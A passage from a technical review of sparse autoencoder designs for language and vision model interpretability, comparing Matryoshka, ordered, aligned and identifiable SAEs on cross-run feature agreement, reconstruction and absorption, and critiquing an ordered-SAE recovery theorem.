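These advantages grew with dictionary size. From 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. As size increased, a meta-SAE found more structure in the directions of BatchTopK SAEs, but about the same amount in those of Matryoshka SAEs.

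The benefits of Matryoshka autoencoders may not extend to small dictionaries. Choi and colleagues found that they had no probing advantage over BatchTopK with 12,288 features and about 128 active. Using the single best feature, Matryoshka scored 0.72 and BatchTopK 0.73 on Pythia-160M, and they scored 0.42 and 0.45 on CLIP. Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear benefit on small models trained to play chess and Othello.

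The number and weighting of the prefixes control how strong the effect is. Using three prefixes instead of five made the SAE behave more like BatchTopK, improving the language model's predictions but increasing absorption. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly more than five did but made the features harder to explain. Giving small prefixes less weight also improved predictions and increased absorption.

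Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. Choi and colleagues found that their own Matryoshka SAEs took 42% to 90% longer to train than BatchTopK SAEs, with the smallest increase for the largest dictionaries. Once trained, the two designs run at the same speed.

### Agreement within one run and between runs

Cutting a Matryoshka SAE down to its first 2,048 features leaves their vectors unchanged, so a label for feature 100 stays valid at every size. This is useful, but it follows from the construction and would hold even if the features were arbitrary. It doesn't show that a second training run, or a separate SAE with 2,048 features, would find the same features.

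In tests with different seeds, Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka BatchTopK scored well below plain BatchTopK on agreement, and Choi and colleagues found the same on four models. These results count against the expectation that Matryoshka SAEs agree better than flat ones, which would follow if absorption makes runs differ, as EleutherAI suggested. Each score below is an average over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

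| Model | Matched cosine, BatchTopK | Matched cosine, Matryoshka | Activation correlation, BatchTopK | Activation correlation, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Matryoshka had the lowest matched cosine of the seven methods on every model. Dead or duplicated features don't explain this, since it had almost none. Its matched features also had less correlated activations, so the difference isn't limited to the decoder directions.

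The dictionary's broad organisation also varied between runs. Choi and colleagues grouped the CLIP features of one run by direction, assigned the features of other runs to the same groups, and compared the group sizes. For Matryoshka SAEs with 12,288 features, the rank correlation of group sizes between runs was only 0.22. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also compares fixed prefixes, random prefixes and a design that ranks every feature, using multiple seeds.

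Choi and colleagues found a similar gap on artificial data with 3,072 true directions. The Zipf exponent sets how much the directions differ in frequency, and at 0 they are all equally common.

| Zipf exponent | Agreement between runs, BatchTopK | Agreement between runs, Matryoshka | Recovery of true directions, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
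| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These data have no hierarchy because each direction is active independently of the others. When all directions are equally common, nothing in the data determines which should come first, but the loss rewards early features for covering as much as possible. This may produce mixtures that differ between runs. The gap narrows from 0.27 to 0.15 as the frequencies become more unequal, which fits this explanation, though it narrows mainly because BatchTopK gets worse. Data with a real hierarchy would be a fairer test.

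A Matryoshka SAE fixes each feature's place before training, which could give it more ways to settle on different solutions. If a feature in the last group happens to start close to a general concept, it can't move to the front, so a feature in the first group has to learn the concept from a worse start. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Adding up the errors of several reconstructions probably isn't the cause in itself, because HierarchicalTopK, whose feature order changes from one input to the next, does this too and was more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

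Firing frequency may also contribute. In the 36,864-feature SAE that averaged 32 active features, only 3 of those came from the second half of the dictionary. The 18,432 features in that half each fire on about 0.016% of tokens on average, versus 0.087% across the whole dictionary. Song and colleagues found that rarely firing features agree less, and a Matryoshka SAE may have more of them. Flat SAEs also have many rare features, so this comparison probably overstates the difference between the two designs. Separate agreement scores for early and late features would show whether the general features are stable and the rest lower the average.

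### Separately trained dictionaries of different sizes

Flat SAEs of different sizes agree more than the literature on splitting suggests. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg) trained TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, with sizes from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every one of the five larger SAEs, while 87% matched between two seeds at the same size. If each feature had an independent 87% chance of matching in each larger SAE, only about 50% would match in all five, rather than 70%, so features that recur at one size tend to recur at the others.

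*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for models that process chemical structures. In layer 1, features in an SAE with 8 times as many features as activation dimensions had an average cosine similarity of 0.940 with their nearest neighbours in an SAE twice that size, the highest of any layer. Agreement was lower when features were matched one to one.

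A shared seed may still be a concern in such tests. Although the matrices have different shapes, a random number generator given the same seed may fill the first rows of both with the same numbers. This concern applies to the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together, because they shared a seed.

Peng and colleagues also question whether nesting is necessary. They argue that a flat SAE loses a general feature at medium sizes and regains it when the dictionary is large enough. Suppose a family has a general concept, "pet", and two specific ones, "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one feature available for this family learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature covers the family. With three, it can learn all three concepts separately.

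They found an example among features for words beginning with "a". For each pair of opening letters, the table gives the share of words on which the SAE's general "a" feature fired.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle SAE, separate features had taken over most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones. Much of the problem may therefore come from setting $k$ too low, and a flat SAE with a higher $k$ might keep its general features without nested losses.

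This is hard to reconcile with a result on Gemma-2-2B, where a flat SAE with 65,536 features had an absorption rate of 0.49. That SAE had an average of 40 active features per input (L0), while Peng and colleagues used 128 at similar dictionary sizes, so the difference in sparsity may explain part of the conflict. They also worked with embeddings of whole texts, which may be organised differently from activations inside a language model. However, raising $k$, the number of active features, lowered agreement between TopK runs on several language models.

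None of these comparisons included a Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained five separate BatchTopK SAEs to match the sizes and sparsities of a Matryoshka SAE's five nested prefixes. The separate SAEs explained more variance at every size, but the researchers compared only reconstruction and its effect on the language model's predictions, not the features. Matching the features in each prefix to those in the separate SAE of the same size would show whether a nested SAE finds the features that small SAEs find when trained separately.

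### Distilled Matryoshka SAEs

Nesting alone doesn't make runs agree, so *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) carries a small set of features, called the core, from one run to the next.

They began with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored the features in its smallest prefix by their influence on the language model's next-token loss. The score for feature $j$ on one token is

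$$\lvert f_j\,(g \cdot d_j)\rvert$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector and $d_j$ has length one. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and points in a direction to which the model's prediction is sensitive. The researchers took the 99th percentile of each feature's scores over many tokens and kept the smallest set of features that made up 90% of the total.

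Only these features' encoder rows carried over to the next run, where they stayed frozen. Everything else, including the decoder and all the biases, started again from random values. After training, the researchers scored the core and the smallest prefix again and selected a new core. They repeated this for seven cycles with 65,536 features, using 500 million tokens. The final core consisted of the 197 features they selected in both of the last two cycles.

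They then trained new SAEs around this core at several sparsity levels. On SAEBench, the test suite Bussmann and colleagues had used, the new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. The gains were clearest on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether features can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. Scores for automated explanations dropped sharply in the sparsest SAEs. The core features didn't count towards the sparsity limit in these runs, but the overall pattern was similar when they did.

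Freezing the encoder rows makes agreement between these SAEs nearly automatic. Any two SAEs with the same core have identical encoder rows for 197 features, whether or not training would have found those rows again. The selection across cycles has the same weakness, because a feature chosen in cycle 6 started cycle 7 with its encoder row already in place. Choosing it again shows that it was still useful, but not that a fresh run had rediscovered it.

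Agreement between decoder directions may not be independent evidence, even though the directions start from random values in each cycle. The encoder row largely determines which tokens a feature fires on, and training then fits the decoder direction to the activations on those tokens, which could be enough to make two decoders agree. The match also need not be exact, and Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that a feature's threshold, firing rate and contribution to the reconstruction can still change.

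In one control, an SAE with 197 random frozen encoder rows almost stopped using them during training, while the distilled core stayed active. The selected rows are therefore more useful than random ones, though rows from any trained SAE might pass the same test. A stronger control would freeze 197 trained features chosen without the seven cycles.

Even perfect agreement on the core would barely change the usual measures, because the core's 197 features are only 0.3% of the dictionary. The method also depended on sparsity. With 20 to 80 active features, few core features survived from one cycle to the next, so the researchers distilled the core with 320 active features.

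## Ordered autoencoders: a fixed rank for every feature

A Matryoshka SAE orders its features only roughly. If its first prefix has 2,048 features, swapping any two of them changes none of the prefix errors, so each run can arrange them differently. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by ending a prefix at every feature. The resulting ordered SAEs arrange features more consistently across runs than Matryoshka SAEs do. But on Gemma-2-2B, only the early features agree better between runs, and average agreement over the whole dictionary is lower.

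### Nested dropout and principal components

The method builds on *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014), whose goal was image codes that remain useful when cut short. An ordinary linear autoencoder doesn't produce such codes. With $K$ hidden units, it finds the subspace of the top $K$ principal components, but the units can be any invertible mixture of these because the decoder can undo the mixing.

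Nested dropout draws a random number $b$ at each training step and drops every unit after the first $b$. Averaged over the draws, the loss is

$$C = \sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b\,C_b$$

where $C_b$ is the reconstruction error from the first $b$ units and $p_b$ is the probability of drawing $b$.

Suppose the data have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. Two units can reconstruct the data perfectly using any two independent directions. If only the first unit is used, and its direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal, the error is $4\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$. This is smallest at $\theta = 0$, so the first unit has to learn the first principal component.

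The general proof uses the fact that principal components minimise every $C_b$ at once: the first component is the best single direction, the first two span the best plane, and so on. They therefore minimise the weighted sum too, and any other minimum of the sum must do equally well on every term. Nesting therefore doesn't increase the reconstruction error of the full set of units here. If the decoder directions must also be orthonormal, the only solution is the principal components in order of variance (up to sign, and provided no two variances are equal).

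But late units learn slowly because most draws drop them. In one experiment by Rippel and colleagues, the hundredth unit took part in only about 3 of every 100,000 draws. Their remedy, unit sweeping, freezes each unit once it converges and keeps training the later ones.

### A prefix for every feature

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to a TopK SAE. For a dictionary of size $m$, the loss is

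$$L(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} p_\ell\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from whichever active features are among the first $\ell$. Unlike a Matryoshka SAE, an ordered SAE includes every prefix length in every batch. That is less work than it sounds, because the reconstruction changes only when the prefix reaches an active feature. An input with $k$ active features has at most $k+1$ different prefix reconstructions.

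To compare the order of features in two runs, Wang and colleagues pair the features as for matched cosine and then compute a rank correlation. If feature $j$ in one run matches feature $\mu(j)$ in the other, orderedness is

$$\mathrm{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{m}(j-\mu(j))^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Orderedness is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For example, if features 1 to 5 match features 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences in position add up to 4, and orderedness is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The score depends only on positions, so it can be high even when the matched directions are far apart.

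Gerasimov and colleagues say the design makes feature order less ambiguous and improves consistency. These are separate effects. Matched cosine is computed on the best pairing of features, whatever their order, so putting features in the same order can't raise it. It can rise only if the prefix terms change which directions the SAE learns. They could do so by penalising the tilted pairs that Delisle and Tan found in TopK SAEs, since a prefix may include only one member of a pair.

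### The exact-recovery theorem

Wang and colleagues also give a proof that ordered SAEs recover the true dictionary. They assume that every activation vector is a non-negative sum of at most $k$ true directions and that these directions meet the spark condition. They number the directions from the one active on the most inputs to the one active on the fewest. According to their theorem, any global minimum of the ordered loss has exactly these directions, in this order, with the true activation values. The theorem allows the encoder to be any function, so it does not account for the encoder's limitations.

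The theorem relies on a lemma that any minimum of the ordered loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary. A small example, which is not in the paper, contradicts this lemma. Nesting can therefore increase the full dictionary's error at the optimum, unlike in the linear case.

Suppose data points of length one lie on two directions 60° apart, 55% on the first and 45% on the second. Only one feature may be active at a time. The first prefix has a weight of 0.6, and the full dictionary of two features has a weight of 0.4. With the true dictionary, the first feature alone reconstructs nothing on 45% of the points. Alternatively, the first feature can lie midway between the two directions and be used for every point. It is then 30° from each point and leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$.

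| Dictionary | Error, first feature only | Error, full dictionary | Ordered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | 0.45 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
| First feature midway, second unused | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The midway dictionary has a lower loss than the true dictionary, so the true dictionary does not minimize the loss. The minimum is slightly lower again, at 0.246, with the first feature about 25° from the more common direction. The example meets the theorem's conditions because the two directions are independent and all activation values are positive. Adding a third, rarer direction in the same plane would give more directions than dimensions, as in a typical SAE, and the true dictionary would still not minimize the loss.

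The lemma's proof fails when the last feature is never active, as in the midway dictionary. Wang and colleagues argue that removing this feature would strictly lower the loss unless the reconstruction were already perfect. But an unused feature adds nothing to any reconstruction, so removing it leaves the loss unchanged. Using the feature for the points on the second direction doesn't help either, because the full dictionary then reconstructs them better but the first prefix no longer reconstructs them at all.

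The other half of the proof, which covers the case where the last feature is active, also has a gap. It reduces the error by turning that feature towards the part of the data the SAE still fails to reconstruct. This works only if that part is correlated with the feature's activation values, which is not proved. When the error is at a minimum, the feature already has its best direction, so turning it cannot reduce the error further.

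Nesting can therefore make reconstruction worse even with perfect training. In the example, two features could reconstruct every point exactly, but the ordered loss is lower for a dictionary that fails to reconstruct about a quarter of the squared length. How often this happens depends on the weights and how much the directions overlap. Here the true dictionary has the lower loss if the first prefix has a weight below about 0.55, and if the directions were at right angles, it would have the lower loss at any weight below 1.

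The order in the theorem is also wrong in general, because squared error depends on the size of activations as well as their frequency. Suppose two directions are at right angles, one active on 60% of inputs with value 1 and the other on 40% with value 2. Putting the more frequent direction first leaves an error of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6 in the first prefix, while the opposite order leaves 0.6. The loss is therefore lower when the less frequent direction comes first.

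### Mixed features in narrow prefixes

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the same problem in other SAEs. An SAE with too few features to represent every concept can lower its reconstruction error by mixing related concepts, which they call hedging.

In their simplest hierarchical example, a general concept is active on a quarter of inputs, and a specific one is active on a fifth of those. A one-feature SAE learns a feature that tilts towards the specific concept, as in the "Lily" example. The feature's cosine with the specific concept is about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the specific concept never appears without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often.

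Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement expected from random directions and compared the result with that of an SAE trained on the same tokens without new features. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536.

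In a Matryoshka SAE, each prefix of the feature list has to work as a small SAE, which reduces absorption but increases hedging. An ordered SAE extends this requirement to a prefix of just one feature.

Hedging and absorption push the general feature's encoder in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by changing the prefix weights. Using five prefixes on Gemma-2-2B, they set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next longer one's. A multiple of about 0.75 beat both equal weights and an SAE without nesting on several interpretability tests. They didn't find a weighting that was best on every test, and they show that a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature at once. We don't yet know whether this weighting makes runs agree better.

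### Results on artificial data

Wang and colleagues first tested their design on vectors that each combined five of 100 random directions in 80 dimensions. The directions' frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.2. They trained each design with ten random seeds and chose the settings with the lowest reconstruction error. Training began with many active features and gradually reduced the number to five.

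| Design | Agreement between runs | Recovery of true directions | Orderedness against truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE is best on every measure. Its gain in recovery is much larger than its gain in agreement, so agreement alone would greatly understate its advantage over the plain SAE. If every direction the ordered SAE learned had a cosine of 0.814 with the true one and the runs' errors were unrelated, two runs would agree at about 0.814² = 0.66, close to the observed agreement. The plain SAE's runs resemble one another more than they resemble the true directions, so they probably share some errors.

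The reconstruction result surprised Wang and colleagues. It suggests that the plain TopK SAE trained badly, because it could have used the same weights as the ordered SAE and reached the same low error, which is the only thing its loss measures. Part of the ordered SAE's advantage may come from unit sweeping, a training schedule that freezes one more feature at regular intervals. The paper doesn't make clear whether the baselines got a comparable schedule.

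A second experiment, closer to that of Song and colleagues, used 32 true directions in 16 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the directions were about equally common, the ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all recovered them with an average cosine of about 0.9, and their agreement between runs was similar. The ordered SAE still arranged its features better, with an orderedness of about 0.5 against the truth, but its reconstruction error was higher than TopK's. The large gain in the first experiment therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of ordering.

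The prefix weights in this second experiment used the same Zipf exponent as the data. Researchers don't know the true feature frequencies in a language model, so the ordered and Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage that they wouldn't have in practice.

Reconstruction error also gave little indication of which dictionaries were stable, since rare features contribute so little to it. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that gives every true direction equal weight. For each direction, they take the inputs on which it is active and compare its true contribution, $c^*$, with the contribution of the matching feature, $\hat{c}$:

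$$r_j = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert c^*_j - \hat{c}_j\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert c^*_j\rVert^2}$$

The average of $r_j$ over all directions tracked stability much better than ordinary reconstruction error did. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a badly recovered direction worsens both the average and the stability score. The average also requires knowing the true dictionary, so researchers can't compute it for a language model.

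### Early and late features on language models

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues trained nine seeds of each design without unit sweeping, using 4,096 features with 80 active. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the restricted solution space or to limited tuning. The two-direction example makes the first explanation plausible. The researchers compared checkpoints with similar losses to make the comparison fairer. If this meant training the ordered SAEs for longer, the extra training may have increased the agreement between their seeds.

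The ordered SAEs reached an orderedness of almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAEs. Orderedness in the fixed-prefix SAEs was close to zero for the first 128 features, which is expected because those features all belong to the first prefix.

When the researchers compared only the early features, ordered SAEs had a higher matched cosine between runs than random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs. They fell behind when the comparison grew to somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Over the full dictionary, they agreed less than either Matryoshka design.

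Even the advantage among early features may partly reflect their order. Wang and colleagues seem to cut both dictionaries to the same length before matching them. If both are cut to the first 200 features, a feature that ranks 100th in one run and 300th in the other loses its counterpart, even if its direction is identical in both runs. Matching the early features of one run against the whole dictionary of the other would remove this effect.

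The results on layer 3 of Pythia-70M were less favourable. With five seeds and 50 million tokens, the ordered SAEs agreed with each other better than random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs did only up to about the first 128 features. Fixed-prefix Matryoshka SAEs agreed better than ordered ones, though their features were less consistently ordered. The pattern was the same on two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Orderedness and agreement were about 0.1 to 0.2 lower between runs trained on different collections.

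Neither test included a plain TopK or BatchTopK SAE. Matryoshka SAEs have agreed less between runs than BatchTopK SAEs, so an ordered SAE that scores below Matryoshka on average would probably score below BatchTopK too. A direct comparison at the same size and sparsity could show otherwise.

Another missing baseline is an ordinary SAE whose features researchers sort after training, for example by how often they fire. Sorting would give every feature a rank without changing any decoder direction, so it could raise orderedness without worsening reconstruction or matched cosine. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared Matryoshka training with a related approach, pruning an ordinary SAE to different sizes. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed better, but the pruned ones were more interpretable. The study didn't test ordered SAEs,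 but it suggests that researchers who only need a ranking may not have to build it into the loss.

### Late features stay near their starting weights

Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same seed, one on the Pile and the other on Dolma. For the ordered design, orderedness across the full dictionary was close to 1, and the matched cosine was about 0.8. Both figures were much higher than for runs with different seeds. Random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs benefited less from a shared seed.

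The two dictionaries were identical before training, so both scores started at 1. The researchers suspect that the late features changed little during training. When they compared trained SAEs with their own starting weights, full-dictionary orderedness had barely fallen in ordered SAEs but had dropped substantially in random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs.

Orderedness alone is weak evidence that feature directions changed little during training, because a feature could move far from its starting direction and still be closer to it than to any other feature's. The matched cosine of 0.8 between SAEs trained from the same seed on different text is stronger evidence. That agreement would be hard to explain by SAEs converging on the same features regardless of where they started, because runs with different seeds agreed much less, even on the same text.

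Brzozowski and Chung raised the same problem about archetypal SAEs. Wang and colleagues avoid it in their main comparisons by using different seeds. In those runs, late features that stay near unrelated random directions are unlikely to match, which probably explains why the ordered SAEs' average agreement was so low.

The loss trains late features only weakly, because feature $j$ affects only the prefixes that include it. Its total weight is $p_j + p_{j+1} + \dots + p_m$, so the last feature counts in just one term. The limit on active features makes this worse, since a late feature that fires takes the place of an early one that would have improved many more prefixes.

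Slow training may be hard to avoid even without the limit. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, studied nested dropout with the random draws replaced by their average, as in the ordered SAE. They examined the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvature of the loss near its minimum. A high value makes gradient descent slow. For $K$ units, it is at least

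$$\frac{8\,\sigma_1^2\,(K-1)^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_K^2}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_K^2$ are the largest and smallest variances among the top $K$ principal components. With 4,096 units this would be more than 130 million, even with the best choice of prefix weights. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction error fell quickly while the units were still far from the individual components, and with many units the method failed to align them within 50,000 passes over the data. The bound applies to linear autoencoders, so it may not carry over to SAEs, but it does show that a good reconstruction error is no sign that the order has been learned.

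Undertrained late features could also affect another result from Wang and colleagues. Following the stitching method of Leask and colleagues, they inserted features from SAEs with 65,536 features into SAEs with 4,096 and sorted the inserted features by their effect on reconstruction.

| Design | Error fell ("novel") | Error rose ("reconstruction") | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73.8% | 21.2% | 5.0% |
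| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 52.7% | 11.4% | 35.9% |
| Ordered | 33.8% | 64.8% | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that small ordered SAEs are more complete, because larger ones have less to add. But inserting a nearly random direction would also raise the error. If many of the 65,536 features had barely trained, they would be classed as "reconstruction" features without duplicating anything in the smaller SAE. Checking how far each inserted feature had moved from its starting direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

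## Constraints on the encoder and the weights

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 restrict the encoder, the weights or the biases, and leave the decoder directions free and unordered. Their runs had different starting weights, so a shared start is less of a concern than which features the agreement score counts. Some of these designs change how many features are dead or duplicated, and that alone can change the score.

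### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* starts from what Brzozowski and Chung call the alignment score, the inner product of a feature's encoder row $e_i$ and its decoder direction $d_i$. If an activation vector is exactly $f\,d_i$, the feature's pre-activation is $f\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$, ignoring biases. The encoder returns the correct value, $f$, if the score is 1, but the feature doesn't respond to its own direction if the score is 0. In trained SAEs, the scores fall into two clusters, one near zero. In one SAE, features with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (correlation of 0.65).

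Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every feature. Gradient descent adjusts a free vector $t_i$, and the encoder row is

$$e_i = t_i + \frac{1 - t_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

For example, if $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $t_i = (0.3, 0.4)$, the encoder row is $(1, 0.4)$. The formula changes only the component along the decoder direction, here from 0.3 to 1.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this coupling removes a freedom to rotate that lets runs settle on different dictionaries. But it removes only one dimension from each encoder row, 768 to 767 on Pythia-160M, and rules out no decoder direction. It even allows the tilted pairs that Delisle and Tan found in TopK SAEs, where $d_\pm = \cos\varphi\,v \pm \sin\varphi\,u$ together reconstruct a vector along $v$. The encoder rows

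$$e_\pm = \frac{1}{2\cos\varphi}\,v \pm \frac{1}{2\sin\varphi}\,u$$

give both features the value they need, and each has an inner product of ½ + ½ = 1 with its decoder direction. Every such pair still has zero loss under TopK. If unstable features come from different choices of basis within a shared subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose, the constraint doesn't choose the basis. It could still lead training towards similar dictionaries, but only experiments can show that.

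There is good evidence that aligned training improves reconstruction and reduces dead features. Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens. At equal sparsity, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones, and with 4,096 features the share of dead features fell from about 20% to almost zero. The improvement persisted at 500 million tokens. Weight tying, a stricter rule that sets $e_i = d_i$, also reduced dead features but made reconstruction worse. Aligned training adds no loss term and no setting to tune. Its one measured drawback is that, on Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better at removing a spurious concept when about 110 or fewer features were active.

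The evidence on stability is more limited. Brzozowski and Chung compared runs with different seeds throughout training, the kind of test they had said archetypal SAEs needed, using TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma. Aligned runs were more similar to each other than unaligned runs were from early in training, and the difference grew. They plot nearest-neighbour cosine similarity but don't report the scores or say whether they included dead features.

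That omission could matter a lot. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. If 20% of the standard SAE's features were dead and pointed in random directions, while the live ones averaged 0.8, the overall average would be 0.66. Reviving the dead features and raising them to 0.8 would increase that average by 0.14, even if the features that were already live became no more stable.

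### One dictionary, two sets of activations

Two runs can learn exactly the same dictionary, with a matched cosine of 1, and still activate different features on the same input. Suppose two of the dictionary's decoder directions are 10° apart, an activation vector of length one lies midway between them, and only one feature may fire. Either feature, with a value of 0.996, leaves a squared error of 0.008, so one run's encoder might activate the first feature and the other run's encoder the second. Someone labelling features from the texts that activate them could then give the same direction two different labels.

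*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves an exact version of this for two or more active features. Its construction adds near-copies of two existing directions. For example, if the existing directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the near-copies could be (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), both scaled to length one. The vector (1, 1) is then the sum of the original pair with values of 1, and also the sum of the near-copies with values of about 0.91. Both sums reconstruct the vector exactly, but they share no active features. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

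The researchers measured the problem by pairing the features of two runs and dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the PW-MCC was 0.81 but this overlap was only 0.40. With 40 features active per token, the two runs would share about 23. Part of the shortfall must come from the dictionaries, which didn't match perfectly.

### Penalising overlap between directions that compete

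The remedy borrows a condition from compressed sensing called the restricted isometry property. It requires a dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

In the 10° example, the two possible codes differ by about (1, −1), which has a squared length of 2. Multiplying this difference by the dictionary reduces its squared length to 0.03. The two codes therefore give nearly the same reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't be used to tell which one is right.

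Checking all sparse codes is infeasible, so the researchers penalise only sets of features that compete on real inputs. For each input they take the set $S$ of the $2k$ features with the largest pre-activations, ignoring sign. If $D_S$ contains their decoder directions, all of length one, the penalty is

$$R(S) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big((D_S^\top D_S)^2\big)}{|S|} - 1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S}\cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

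In words, it adds up each feature's squared cosines with its competitors and averages the totals. For the pair 10° apart it is 0.97.

According to a second theorem in the paper, two SAEs must have nearly matching dictionaries and activations if they satisfy the relaxed condition, reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and are given inputs with varied enough combinations of features. While checking the proof by computer, the researchers found that their assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. The theorem still requires a small error on almost every input, which real SAEs don't achieve.

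They call the resulting SAE iSAE. It also replaces TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values largest in size and lets them be negative, so one signed feature can replace two with opposite directions. A further version, iSAE-ME, runs the encoder five times:

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(S_{enc}\,z^{(i-1)} + W_{enc}(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

The learned matrix $S_{enc}$ lets active features suppress others that would represent the same part of the input, which a one-pass encoder cannot do.

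All versions had 4,096 features with 40 active and used the same training recipe, which included an auxiliary loss for dead features. Changing the seed changed the starting weights.

| Model | Design | Squared error | PW-MCC | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
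| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Most of the gain comes from AbsTopK. Adding the isometry penalty slightly lowers dictionary agreement on both models. It raises the overlap of active features on DINOv2 but lowers it on Pythia. The multi-step encoder has the best reconstruction but the lowest agreement. No version improves both reconstruction and stability on real activations, although the paper presents its designs as improving both.

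The penalty may have had little to fix, because the average overlap among competing features was modest from the start. The TopK dictionary on Pythia scored 0.18 on the penalty, and iSAE lowered that to 0.11. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A low average doesn't rule out a few nearly parallel pairs, though.

Results on artificial data look far better. PW-MCC rose from 0.61 with TopK to 0.94 with AbsTopK and 0.999 with the multi-step encoder. But the test favours signed features, because about half the true values in those data are negative and TopK needs a second feature pointing the other way to represent them.

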